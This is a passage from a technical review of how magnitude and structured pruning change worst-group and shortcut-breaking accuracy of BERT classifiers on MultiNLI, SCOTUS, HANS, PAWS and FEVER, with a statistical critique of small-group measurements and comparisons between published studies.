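Overall accuracy varied much less than worst-group accuracy. With SCER, the retraining method that gave BERT its highest worst-group accuracy in that study, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.15 points for overall accuracy and 1.74 points for the worst group. The group's small size also led to an exact tie. Three methods applied to RoBERTa each averaged 67 correct out of 87 examples, or 77.01%.

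Gee and colleagues do not report the spread between their seeds. Their test groups are at least ten times as large as this one, so the spread on MultiNLI is probably smaller than 4 points.

### The lowest of several noisy accuracies

Another problem with worst-group accuracy is that it is the minimum of several measurements that each contain error, which favours groups whose measured accuracy happens to be too low. In any sample, the minimum is no higher than the measured accuracy of the truly worst group, so on average it is at or below that group's true accuracy.

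If two groups both have a true accuracy of 64% and their measured accuracies have a standard error of 1.4 points, either group may score lower, and the lower score will average about 63.2%, or 0.8 points below the true value. If one group is truly five points worse than the other, it will almost always score lower, and this bias nearly disappears. The bias can distort a comparison between dense and pruned models. If pruning lowers the second-worst group's true accuracy to match the worst group's, measured worst-group accuracy will fall by about 0.8 points on average, even though the worst group's true accuracy has not changed.

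Averaging over seeds does not remove the bias if the researcher first takes the minimum across groups, as Gee and colleagues do. If group A scores 60% and then 68% in two runs, while group B scores 68% and then 60%, the worst-group accuracy is 60% in both runs, even though each group averages 64%. Averaging each group's accuracy over the runs before taking the minimum would reduce the bias.

More groups make the bias larger. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark of photographs redrawn in different visual styles, gives an approximate formula for G groups with the same expected accuracy μ and the same standard deviation σ:

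expected minimum ≈ μ − σ × √(2 ln G)

The approximation works well when there are many groups but exaggerates the bias when there are few. With six groups and normally distributed errors, the expected minimum is 1.27σ below μ, but the approximation gives 1.89σ. The benchmark has up to 144 groups, and on its smaller datasets worst-group accuracy fell almost to zero while overall accuracy stayed fairly high.

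A measure this noisy is also a poor guide for choosing training settings. On bird images with 64 groups, choosing settings by validation worst-group accuracy gave a test worst-group accuracy of 84%, while choosing them by the average of the three worst groups gave 94%. The gain was smaller on most of the other datasets, and there was none on dog images.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found a related bias in six measures of how much accuracy differs between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group. They divided about 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. The measures showed differences even when every group had the same true accuracy.

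They then examined an income classifier trained on census data. The usual calculation indicated clear differences between racial groups, and between age groups, in how often the classifier recognised high earners. After they corrected for sampling variation, the data were also consistent with no difference.

### Supreme Court opinions, with groups of three to six

All these problems are most severe in SCOTUS, the third dataset that Gee and colleagues used. The classifier reads an opinion of the US Supreme Court and assigns it to one of 11 issue areas, such as civil rights or federalism. The attribute is whether the decision was liberal or conservative, which makes 22 groups. The test set has only 931 opinions, and five groups have between three and six each: both privacy groups, both groups about attorneys, and the liberal decisions on relations between states.

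The table gives their results for unstructured magnitude pruning, averaged over five seeds.

| Sparsity | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.62 | 50.36 |
| 20% | 82.42 | 44.62 |
| 40% | 82.34 | 50.82 |
| 60% | 81.52 | 50.00 |
| 80% | 74.40 | 0.00 |

Average accuracy falls by 8.2 points at 80% sparsity. This is too large to be explained by sampling error alone, since the standard error of an average over 931 opinions is between 1.2 and 1.4 points. The damage was not confined to the smallest groups. The five smallest contain 23 opinions, or 2.5% of the test set, so even complete failure on all of them would lower the average by at most 2.5 points. The other 17 groups must account for at least 5.7 points.

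The worst-group figures show no clear trend up to 60% sparsity. In a group of four opinions, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by 25 points. If it happens in one of the five runs, it can lower the published average by 5 points. The dip from 50.36% to 44.62% at 20% sparsity is therefore about the size of one changed answer in one run. Another SCOTUS result, 3.34% after dynamic quantization, would result if the worst group had one correct answer out of six in one run and none in the other four.

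The zero at 80% sparsity is more informative because accuracy cannot be negative, so an average of zero means that in every run at least one group had no correct answers. The failure therefore does not depend on an unlucky seed. But all five runs used the same opinions, so they are not five independent samples of how the network handles such cases.

Nor does a score of zero mean that the network would misclassify every similar opinion. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero here, which would imply complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn about this failure and show that the usual error bars are too narrow for small samples in general. In their simulations with 100 examples, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. When a classifier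 gets none of n examples right, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

upper limit = 1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

The upper limit on true accuracy is 56% for a group of three and 39% for a group of six. The published average does not show which group scored zero, so either limit could apply. Both limits may be too low, because this group is the lowest-scoring of 22. If the true accuracy in all five of the smallest groups were 30%, a random test set with groups of these sizes would contain at least one group with no correct answers about 70% of the time.

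One possible explanation is that the heavily pruned network stopped predicting the rarest labels. Only 66 of the 7,417 training opinions concern attorneys, and a network that never predicted this label would score zero on both groups of attorney opinions. Gee and colleagues also found zero worst-group accuracy in the three smallest networks they tested, which other researchers had trained to imitate larger models, and they suggest that a network needs a minimum size to fit the small groups. Counting how often each pruned network predicted each label would show whether it had stopped predicting the rare ones.

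## Accuracy by sparsity on the MultiNLI groups

The smallest MultiNLI group has 886 test examples, so its accuracy can be estimated much more precisely than that of a Supreme Court group with three to six. In an appendix, Gee and colleagues used MultiNLI to measure how unstructured pruning affects average and worst-group accuracy. They removed the smallest 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the weights in every layer of BERT-base and compared the results with the dense model. They trained with batches of 32 sentence pairs, a learning rate of 0.00002 and at most 128 word pieces per pair. They used five seeds at each of the five sparsity levels, including the dense model, for a total of 25 classifiers.

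### Results with three labels

The table gives their accuracies in percent, with the changes from the dense model in points.

| Sparsity | Average accuracy | Change | Worst-group accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.58 | – | 64.06 | – |
| 20% | 81.92 | −0.66 | 66.20 | +2.14 |
| 40% | 81.84 | −0.74 | 67.30 | +3.24 |
| 60% | 81.44 | −1.14 | 63.12 | −0.94 |
| 80% | 74.32 | −8.26 | 40.34 | −23.72 |

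Up to 60% sparsity, the average does not hide a loss in the worst group. At 20% and 40%, average accuracy falls slightly while worst-group accuracy rises. If the worst group is "neutral, with negation", which has 1,148 test examples, the gain at 40% amounts to 37 more correct answers and the loss at 60% to 11 fewer, which is well within sampling error. A later section discusses why light pruning might help this group.

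At 80% both measures fall, and the gap between them grows from 18 points at 60% sparsity to 34.

Gee and colleagues write that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI "generally worsens" as sparsity increases, and add that the drop at 80% is large. Only the last step of the table fits "generally worsens" well. Worst-group accuracy also drops by 4.2 points between 40% and 60% sparsity, but most of that drop reverses an earlier rise, and accuracy ends less than a point below the dense model. An engineer who read only that worst-group accuracy "generally worsens" would expect a gradual decline, whereas the measurements show little net change up to 60% and a collapse by 80%.

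A steady worst-group figure does not guarantee that every small group kept its accuracy. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) gives the accuracy of dense BERT on each of the six groups after ordinary training:

| Label | No negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 80.4 | 94.8 |
| Entailment | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Neutral | 78.6 | 66.6 |

Gee and colleagues published accuracies for every group only for their distilled models, which are smaller networks trained to imitate larger ones. Their pruning results therefore cannot rule out a large drop in a group other than the worst one. For example, if pruning to 40% sparsity had lowered "entailment, with negation" from 81.4% to 68%, that group would still be above the published worst-group accuracy of 67.30%, and the average would have fallen by only 0.1 points.

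### Where the 8.3 points come from

At 80% sparsity, the worst group, "neutral, with negation", accounts for only 0.22 points of the fall in average accuracy (its 0.0093 share of the examples × its 23.7-point drop). The pruned classifier makes about 10,200 more mistakes than the dense one, and only about 270 of them are in this group. The other five groups lost 8.1 points on average.

Pruning may have changed which group is worst. If "entailment, with negation" fell from about 81% to 40% and became the worst group, its drop would lower average accuracy by 0.3 points, still a small part of the total decline.

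The published figures also imply that pruning reduced accuracy on hypotheses without negation words. Because 40.34% is the worst-group figure, no group can have a lower mean accuracy. The three groups with negation words make up 7.0% of the test set, so even if all three had fallen from 100% to 40.34%, they would account for only 4.2 points of the 8.3-point drop in average accuracy. The groups without negation words must therefore have lost at least 4.4 points on average. The drop in average accuracy at 80% sparsity is large enough to reveal a problem, but the worst group's drop is almost three times as large.

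A classifier with an average accuracy of 74% might do badly on its hardest group whether or not it had been pruned. Among the distilled models, BERT-Small, with 29 million parameters, has an average accuracy of 75.86% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.40%. BERT-Mini, with 11 million, has 72.62% and 40.50%. The model at 80% sparsity falls between them on average accuracy and is about level with BERT-Mini on the worst group, so heavy pruning produced roughly the same imbalance as a much smaller network.

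The loss fell less heavily on the worst group under dynamic quantization, which removes no weights. It lowered average accuracy by 5.8 points and worst-group accuracy by 5.6. The worst group's loss therefore depends on the compression method as well as on the drop in average accuracy.

### Two labels at a time

Gee and colleagues also made three simpler datasets from MultiNLI, each with two of the three labels and four groups instead of six. The table gives worst-group accuracy at every sparsity level, and the last two columns give the losses between 0% and 80% sparsity.

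| Labels | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Worst-group loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction or neutral | 67.80 | 69.48 | 69.16 | 66.70 | 38.72 | 29.1 | 8.2 |
| Contradiction or entailment | 85.24 | 85.32 | 85.28 | 84.52 | 70.38 | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| Entailment or neutral | 84.52 | 82.34 | 84.06 | 84.50 | 76.28 | 8.2 | 5.9 |

In all three versions, worst-group accuracy stays within 2.2 points of the dense model's up to 60% sparsity. These separate training runs repeat the three-label pattern, although the test examples are largely the same.

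The losses at 80% differ greatly, and they fit the idea that the classifier relies on negation as a shortcut. The training counts show how useful the shortcut is in each version:

- With contradiction and neutral, 85% of the hypotheses that contain a negation word are contradictions, compared with 46% of the others.
- With contradiction and entailment, the figures are 88% and 46%.
- With entailment and neutral, a negation word is almost uninformative. Neutral examples make up 57% of the hypotheses with negation and 50% of those without.

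In the last version, the worst group lost only 2.3 points more than the average. This version includes both rare MultiNLI groups, "entailment, with negation" and "neutral, with negation", with as few training examples as before. The worst-group accuracy is 76.28%, so each of these groups must have a mean accuracy of at least that. Rarity alone therefore does not explain the collapse. Accuracy on neutral sentences with negation seems to depend on whether "contradiction" is one of the possible answers.

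Contradiction or neutral is also the version in which worst-group accuracy at 80% sparsity is worse than chance. It is 38.72%, while guessing between the two labels at random would get about half of every group right. The paper does not name the worst group. The two groups without negation words contain 42% and 49% of the test examples in this version. If either had an accuracy of 38.72%, the average could be at most 74.3%, even if every other answer were correct. The published average is 78.52%, so in at least one run the worst group must have had negation words. The likely candidate is "neutral, with negation", where the only possible mistake is to answer "contradiction".

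The loss is twice as large with neutral as with entailment, but the strength of the shortcut does not explain this, because negation predicts contradiction slightly better in the entailment version. The reason may be that BERT has other evidence that keeps it from calling an entailed sentence a contradiction. Dense accuracy is 12 points lower on neutral examples with a negation word than on those without one, but only 2 points lower for entailment.

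Word overlap may be part of that evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava found that rewriting examples to remove negation words from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by 7.9 points on average. Removing words shared by the premise and hypothesis lowered its probability for entailment by 11 to 15 points. These figures are upper limits for each pattern, since the rewrites often removed several patterns at once. An entailed hypothesis often repeats words from its premise, which would pull the classifier towards "entailment" even if the hypothesis contains "never". A neutral hypothesis adds something that the premise leaves open, so it may contain less evidence to offset the negation word.

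Gee and colleagues built the two-label versions to study task complexity, defined by the number of groups. They suggest that complexity matters little, because accuracy improved with fewer groups but the trend across models stayed about the same. Their pruning results support this and also show that the choice of labels matters a great deal. Although all three versions have four groups, the loss in worst-group accuracy at 80% sparsity ranges from 8 to 29 points.

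### Removing attention heads instead of weights

The PR20, PR40, PR60 and PR80 models in the paper's main text are easy to confuse with the ones above, but they use structured pruning. Gee and colleagues ranked BERT's attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer, by the size of their query, key and value weights, and removed the lowest-ranked 20% to 80%. They did not prune the feed-forward networks or the embedding table.

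| Percentage removed | Parameters left after removing heads | Average, heads | Worst group, heads | Average, weights | Worst group, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104 million | 82.08 | 61.24 | 81.92 | 66.20 |
| 40% | 98 million | 81.50 | 60.92 | 81.84 | 67.30 |
| 60% | 93 million | 80.72 | 61.24 | 81.44 | 63.12 |
| 80% | 87 million | 78.78 | 52.64 | 74.32 | 40.34 |

PR80 removes heads but keeps 87 of the original 109 million parameters, so it loses only about a fifth of the network. Unstructured pruning at 80% sets at least 67 million weights to zero, roughly three times as many as PR80 removes. This difference matters when comparing the two methods at 80%, where removing heads looks much less harmful than removing individual weights.

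PR80 removes about 23 million weights, so a fairer comparison is with unstructured pruning at 20% sparsity, which removes about 17 million, or 22 million if it also prunes the embedding table. PR80's average accuracy is 3.1 points lower than the unstructured model's, and its worst-group accuracy is 13.6 points lower. Removing a head discards its large weights along with its small ones, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

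The two methods also differ at lower pruning levels. Removing 20% to 60% of the heads lowers worst-group accuracy by about 3 points, while removing 20% or 40% of the individual weights raises it. Gee and colleagues describe the trends as similar, but the appendix does not show the loss from unstructured pruning that the results for heads would suggest at these levels.

The label pair has the same effect whether pruning removes attention heads or single weights. In PR80, worst-group accuracy fell by 17.6 points for contradiction or neutral, 5.8 for contradiction or entailment, and 2.5 for entailment or neutral. Heavy pruning therefore does the most harm where negation misleads the classifier.

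### Whether the models trained again after pruning

Gee and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the network after unstructured pruning. If they did not, the results would have little relevance to normal practice.

Several clues suggest that Gee and colleagues fine-tuned the models after pruning them. They report training each compressed model with five seeds. They also criticise two quantization methods for lacking a fine-tuning step after compression, which would be odd if their pruned models lacked one too. The instructions published with their code describe the main script as the one that fine-tunes the compressed models. None of this evidence refers specifically to the unstructured pruning experiment.

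The accuracies also suggest that the network was trained after pruning. The average losses of 1.1 points at 60% sparsity and 8.3 at 80% are close to the 1.3 and 7.2 points that Gordon and colleagues measured with training after pruning. *Adapting by Pruning* (2021) compared pruning methods while keeping the surviving BERT weights at their original values, and found that all but its own method lost accuracy rapidly once sparsity reached 50% to 70%. That experiment is not directly comparable because it never fine-tuned the weights, but a loss of 1.1 points at 60% would still be surprisingly small for a network that had not been trained after pruning.

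### Limits of the experiment

The pruning experiment does not report the spread between seeds, but *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of training methods, suggests how large it might be. It reports a worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI of 69.5% ± 0.3 for ordinary training and 69.3% ± 1.5 for a method that minimises the worst group's loss. If the spread in the pruning experiment were as small as the first, seeds alone would be unlikely to produce the 3.2-point rise at 40% sparsity. With a spread like the second, the rise would be much less certain. The published figures are also compatible with a true loss of two or three points at 60% sparsity.

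Dense worst-group accuracy also varies between studies, from 64.06% in Gee and colleagues' work to 69.5% in *Change is Hard*. Differences in training can evidently matter more than pruning up to 60%. The pruning experiment presumably used the same training recipe at every sparsity, but early stopping could still have affected the comparison. The paper does not specify whether training stopped based on average or worst-group validation accuracy, and the two may lead to different stopping points.

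There are no measurements of worst-group accuracy between 60% and 80% sparsity, where the collapse begins. In Gordon and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy on MultiNLI at 70% sparsity was 3.6 points below the dense model's, about half of the loss at 80%. Worst-group accuracy could have declined in the same way or fallen earlier. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, describes another study in which BERT reached 70% sparsity without doing worse at its pretraining task, and the pruned network transferred well to other tasks. That study measured overall performance, so it does not establish that a small group would keep its accuracy at 70%.

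All of these results come from BERT-base, and other networks have very different worst-group accuracies before pruning. *AGRO* (2022), a study of methods for finding groups with high error rates, measured dense worst-group accuracies on MultiNLI of 65.9% for BERT-base, 73.0% for RoBERTa-base and 84.8% for DeBERTa-base, a later network of similar design. DeBERTa-base was only 2.2 points less accurate on its worst group than on average. Longer training with larger batches raised RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 77.3%, while its average rose by 0.3 points. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa, like BERT, used negation words in the hypothesis as a shortcut, but it ignored three narrower patterns tied to contradiction that BERT used.

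The sparsity at which accuracy collapses also depends on the network and the pruning method. *Magnitude Pruning of Large Pretrained Transformer Models with a Mixture Gaussian Prior* (2024) combines magnitude pruning with a statistical prior on the weights. A newer version of DeBERTa-base, pruned this way to 90% sparsity, had an accuracy of 85.2% on MultiNLI's matched development set and 84.2% on the mismatched set. Both figures are higher than dense BERT's average accuracy in the table above, but they are also averages. Worst-group accuracy at that sparsity could be close to them or far below.

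No one seems to have directly replicated Gee and colleagues' experiment. *As easy as PIE* (2025) comes closest, using pruned BERT classifiers trained from 30 starting points, but it examines individual examples on which pruned and dense models disagree, not groups defined by label and attribute. Zhang (2026), in *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide*, measures worst-group damage in pruned large language models, but the groups are kinds of text, such as rare programming code, and the damage is poorer text prediction. To repeat the experiment, a researcher would need to prune a classifier to several sparsity levels between 60% and 80% and publish the accuracy of all six groups for every seed.

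## Pruned models on inference examples where shortcuts fail

The six MultiNLI groups are defined by negation, so they may not reveal other kinds of damage. A pruned BERT could keep its accuracy on all six and still get worse at working out who did what to whom in a sentence. To look for such damage, researchers have tested pruned models on purpose-built test sets, on "hard" subsets of ordinary test sets, and on the examples that dense and pruned models label differently. The table compares these three approaches with predefined groups.

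| Examples | How researchers choose them | Part of the ordinary test set? | Same for every model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined group | By label and a chosen attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut-breaking test set | They write examples on which a known shortcut often gives the wrong label | No | Yes |
| Hard subset | They keep the examples that a deliberately limited classifier gets wrong | Yes | Yes |
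| Disagreements | They keep the examples that the dense and pruned models label differently | Yes | No |

None of the examples in a specially built test set count towards average accuracy on MultiNLI, so accuracy on that set could fall by any amount while the MultiNLI average stayed the same.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is usually an entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced the HANS test set to find out whether classifiers rely on this pattern. In an invented pair of the same kind, the premise "The pilot thanked the baker" does not entail the hypothesis "The baker thanked the pilot", although the words are identical. In other HANS pairs, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as with "The pilot behind the baker sneezed" and "The baker sneezed". In a third kind, it is a complete clause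 from the premise, as with "If the baker sneezed, the pilot left" and "The baker sneezed".

HANS has 30,000 pairs, and word overlap suggests "entailment" for all of them. That label is correct for exactly half. The rest are labelled "non-entailment", which covers both neutral and contradiction, so a classifier that always followed the shortcut would score 50%. Dense BERT nearly did this in the original experiments, getting 95% to 99% of the entailed pairs right, depending on the type of overlap, and only 4% to 16% of the others.

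The non-entailed half of HANS is like a MultiNLI group in that it combines a label with a property of the text. But its sentences come from templates and differ from most sentences in MultiNLI, so both the unfamiliar sentences and reliance on the shortcut can lower a model's score.

### A large loss on HANS at 60% sparsity

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, pruned BERT-base by magnitude during fine-tuning until it reached the target sparsity. They trained every model, dense or pruned, for five passes through the data and averaged three runs. Besides MultiNLI, they used two other tasks, each with its own shortcut-breaking test sets:

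- FEVER asks whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. The wording of the claim often gives away the label, so the two "symmetric" test sets pair claims and evidence in a way that removes this clue.
- For QQP, the duplicate-question task, the PAWS test sets contain pairs that share most of their words, such as the invented "Is tea better than coffee?" and "Is coffee better than tea?". One set uses Wikipedia sentences and the other uses questions from QQP.

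The table gives accuracy in percent at each sparsity. The MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP rows refer to the ordinary development sets.

| Test set | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 83.4 | 81.8 |
| HANS | 59.8 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 52.8 | 52.2 |
| FEVER | 86.2 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| Symmetric 1 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 56.6 |
| Symmetric 2 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
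| QQP | 90.9 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | 48.9 | 47.2 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 45.4 |
| PAWS (QQP) | 34.7 | 33.5 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 30.7 |

At 60% sparsity, accuracy falls by 0.8 points on MultiNLI and 7.0 points on HANS. The drop on HANS is much larger than the drop in worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI that Gee and colleagues found at the same sparsity, which was less than a point relative to the dense model.

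Du and colleagues describe the HANS result as a drop to random guessing. A score near 50% could also mean that the pruned network labels nearly every pair "entailment", which fits dense BERT's behaviour better. If the dense and pruned networks both got 97% of the entailed pairs right, about the average in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs would have fallen from 23% to 9%. The published figures combine the two halves of HANS, so they cannot confirm this.

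### The relative bias measure

Pruning can lower accuracy on both the ordinary and the special test set. To compare the two losses, Du and colleagues first express the gap between the two accuracies as a fraction of the ordinary accuracy:

relative gap = (ordinary accuracy − special accuracy) / ordinary accuracy

They then divide the pruned model's relative gap by the dense model's and call the result relative bias. For MultiNLI and HANS at 60% sparsity:

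dense model: (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.2898

pruned model: (83.4 − 52.8) / 83.4 = 0.3669

relative bias = 0.3669 / 0.2898 = 1.266

The relative gap is therefore about 27% larger after pruning. At the same sparsity, relative bias is 1.068 for FEVER and 1.061 for QQP, with each task's two special test sets combined. Relative bias is above 1 for every task and sparsity in the table.

However, a lower relative bias does not always mean a better model. From 60% to 70% sparsity, accuracy falls on both MultiNLI and HANS, yet relative bias improves from 1.266 to 1.249. HANS accuracy is already close to 50% and has little further to fall, while MultiNLI accuracy can still drop a long way. A classifier that labeled every example "entailment" would be useless, scoring about 35% on MultiNLI and 50% on HANS, but its relative bias would be −1.42, apparently far better than the dense model's.

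The measure also makes the three tasks hard to compare. A classifier that called every pair a duplicate would score 44.2% on Wikipedia PAWS and 28.2% on QQP PAWS, because those are the shares of duplicates in each set. Dense BERT scores only 4.7 points higher than this on Wikipedia and 6.5 points higher on QQP. Pruning to 60% sparsity removes 3.0 points (64%) of the Wikipedia margin, 2.9 points (45%) of the QQP margin, and 7.0 points (71%) of the 9.8-point margin on HANS. By this comparison, the damage on Wikipedia PAWS is almost as severe as on HANS, although the problem on QQP looks much smaller when measured by relative bias.

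The FEVER losses are less certain. Each symmetric test set has 712 examples, so each accuracy measured on them has a standard error of about 1.8 points, which is similar in size to the losses at 60% sparsity (2.0 and 1.2 points).

Low HANS accuracy may also be typical of weaker BERT models, pruned or not. For comparison, Du and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained with six layers instead of twelve. It scored 81.6% on MultiNLI and 52.2% on HANS, almost the same as the 70% sparse model's 81.8% and 52.2%. Pruning to 70% sparsity therefore did no more harm on HANS than using a smaller network of similar average accuracy. This comparison does not explain the result at 20% sparsity, where HANS accuracy fell by 4.3 points but MultiNLI accuracy did not fall.

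### Easy and hard examples within MultiNLI

HANS tests a shortcut that researchers already knew about, but a hard subset can include examples where several shortcuts fail, even unidentified ones. Du and colleagues used a split of the MultiNLI development set that Gururangan and colleagues had made with a classifier given only the hypothesis. The classifier labeled 5,488 examples correctly, which counted as easy, and mislabeled the other 4,302, which counted as hard.

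The hard subset makes up 44% of the total, far more than the rare MultiNLI groups, so its accuracy has a much smaller standard error. It is also more mixed, because it can include both neutral sentences with "never" and contradictions that have no negation word but whose wording led the hypothesis-only classifier to the wrong label.

At 40% sparsity, accuracy was 91.0% on the easy examples and 74.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. The gap grew to 22.7 points at 85% sparsity, which suggests that the heavily pruned network relied more on clues in the hypothesis and less on comparing the two sentences. Replacing some answers with random guesses would have moved both accuracies towards 33% and narrowed the gap. A classifier that used only the hypothesis clues, like the one that defined the subsets, could have a gap of up to 100 points.

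Du and colleagues conclude that compressed models "overfit" the easy examples. The measurements show only that accuracy fell on both subsets, and fell further on the hard one. The 85% result also comes from a range where they found training unstable, which is why their main experiments stop at 70%.

They also found that the examples classed as hard in the hypothesis-only division tend to be the ones most sensitive to pruning. They recorded each example's loss at five sparsity levels, then labelled the examples whose loss varied little "easy" and the rest "hard". These labels matched the hypothesis-only division on 82.8% of examples, whereas two unrelated divisions in the same proportions would agree on about 51%.

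### An experiment that found small gains

Liu, Meng and colleagues tested magnitude pruning on the same three tasks and got a different result. With ordinary training, their pruned models did slightly better than dense BERT on HANS and PAWS, a gain the paper shows in graphs and calls "small but perceivable". Up to 70% sparsity, the models also kept at least 95% of dense BERT's performance on the ordinary development sets. A training objective designed to discourage shortcuts produced larger gains.

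Between 70% and 90% sparsity, some PAWS scores rose while performance on QQP fell sharply. Liu, Meng and colleagues point out that random guessing can beat a classifier that follows the overlap shortcut, so they discount improvements that come with a large loss on the ordinary task.

The two experiments used similar pruning methods but trained their MultiNLI models differently.

| | Du and colleagues | Liu, Meng and colleagues |
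|---|---|---|
| HANS accuracy after pruning | 4.3 to 7.6 points lower | Slightly higher |
| Runs averaged | 3 | 4 |
| Weights pruned | The 12 Transformer layers | The 12 Transformer layers and the classifier |
| Training of the dense model | 5 passes | 3 passes |
| Training of the pruned model | 5 passes, including pruning | 3 passes before pruning, then 1 to 3.5 more |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
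| Choice of checkpoint | None described | Best accuracy on the MultiNLI development set |

The choice of weights to prune probably explains little, since the classifier's 2,304 weights are a tiny part of the network. Du and colleagues' sparsity percentages almost certainly refer to the Transformer layers, as in the other experiment. They list 43.6 million remaining parameters at 60% sparsity, which is 40% of the whole model, but they left the embedding table unpruned. Reaching that count would mean removing 78% of the weights in the Transformer layers. On the same basis, 85% sparsity would require removing 93 million weights from layers that have only about 84 million.

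Training length is a more likely explanation. Liu, Meng and colleagues began with a dense model that had trained for three passes, then trained it for another half pass after each 10% cut. A model at 60% sparsity had therefore trained for six passes, twice as many as the dense model.

This matters because BERT keeps improving on HANS after its MultiNLI accuracy has levelled off. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports that improving on HANS required longer fine-tuning, which barely changed MultiNLI accuracy in the larger models. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) supports the same conclusion with tests of inference, paraphrase and reading comprehension. The small gains after pruning could therefore come from the extra passes, even if pruning itself had no effect or did some harm.

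Du and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every model five training passes, but this may put the pruned models at a disadvantage. They had to recover from pruning during those passes, while the dense model could use all five to learn the task. A better control would be a dense model that continued training for as long as the pruned one. Testing both models after each pass would show whether pruning lowers HANS accuracy permanently or only delays its rise.

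Checkpoint choice could add to the difference, because the checkpoint with the best MultiNLI accuracy does not necessarily score well on HANS. If MultiNLI accuracy peaks early, the chosen checkpoint may not yet have improved on HANS.

The papers' main conclusions are also compatible. Liu, Meng and colleagues aimed to show that BERT contains sparse subnetworks that resist shortcuts, but ordinary magnitude pruning may not find them. In one test, they used HANS training examples to learn which weights to keep, without changing their values. The resulting networks, at 20% to 70% sparsity, scored nearly 100% on HANS and stayed close to dense BERT on MultiNLI. BERT can therefore solve nearly all HANS examples with only 30% of its weights.

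A model that does well on HANS after training on similar examples may still not have learned a general rule. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, BERT scored 100% after training on examples of every HANS sentence type. But when the training data left out certain types, including entailed pairs with a passive premise, its accuracy on those passive pairs was 0%.

### How much three or four runs can establish

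In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much HANS results vary without pruning. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on HANS pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first.

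The swapped sentences belong to a larger category in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and the correct label is "non-entailment". Accuracy on this category ranged from 5% to 55%. Because the category makes up a sixth of HANS, this range alone could move the overall score by 8.3 points, more than the 7.0-point loss at 60% sparsity. Averages of three runs vary less than single runs, but one unusually good or bad run can still shift them noticeably.

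In experiments by Liu, Meng and colleagues, the HANS scores of four dense BERT-large models had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If BERT-base varies as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 2.0 points. A loss of 7.0 points would then be unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for the 4.3-point loss at 20% sparsity would be weaker. With four runs per model, the standard error would be 1.7 points, so a small gain could easily be noise.

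Du and colleagues also compared every pruned model with the same three dense runs, so the losses in the table are not independent. If those runs happened to do well on HANS, pruning would look harmful at every sparsity. This may partly explain the sudden drop at 20%, where pruning removes only the smallest weights. The further fall from 55.5% to 52.2% between 20% and 70% sparsity does not depend on the dense runs.

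The choice of what to remove can cause as much variation as the seed. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) searched a single fine-tuned BERT for subnetworks that would reproduce its predictions. They removed whole attention heads instead of single weights and did not retrain what remained. Twelve searches with different seeds each produced a subnetwork at 50% sparsity, all within 3% of the full model's accuracy on MultiNLI.

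On HANS pairs like "If the baker sneezed, the pilot left", the accuracy of these subnetworks ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The one that scored 50.2% got only 19.5% of the subject-object swaps right. Another got 41.4% of the swaps right but only 18.0% of the "if" pairs. There are 1,000 examples of each type, so sampling error cannot explain these differences.

These results show that two subnetworks of one model can be equally accurate on MultiNLI but fail on different sentences. An engineer therefore cannot infer a pruned model's HANS accuracy from its MultiNLI accuracy, or its accuracy on one type of HANS pair from its accuracy on another. The results do not measure magnitude pruning itself, which always chooses the same weights from a given trained network.

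### Examples on which dense and pruned models disagree

Disagreements between dense and pruned models can reveal changes without a named shortcut or attribute, or even correct labels. *As easy as PIE* calls the examples on which the models disagree "pruned identified exemplars", or PIEs. To reduce the effect of individual seeds, the study trained 30 dense and 30 pruned models for each setting. An example is a PIE if the label most commonly predicted by the pruned models differs from the one most commonly predicted by the dense models.

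The study's datasets include SNLI, an inference dataset with the same three labels as MultiNLI. The table gives the SNLI results for BERT under iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding. The sparsities exclude the embedding table and the classifier. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Sparsity | Average accuracy | Examples with disagreement | Highest possible accuracy of the pruned majority on them |
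|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.1 | – | – |
| 20% | 88.3 | 5% | about 32% |
| 50% | 84.7 | 11% | about 25% |
| 70% | 79.9 | 16% | about 18% |
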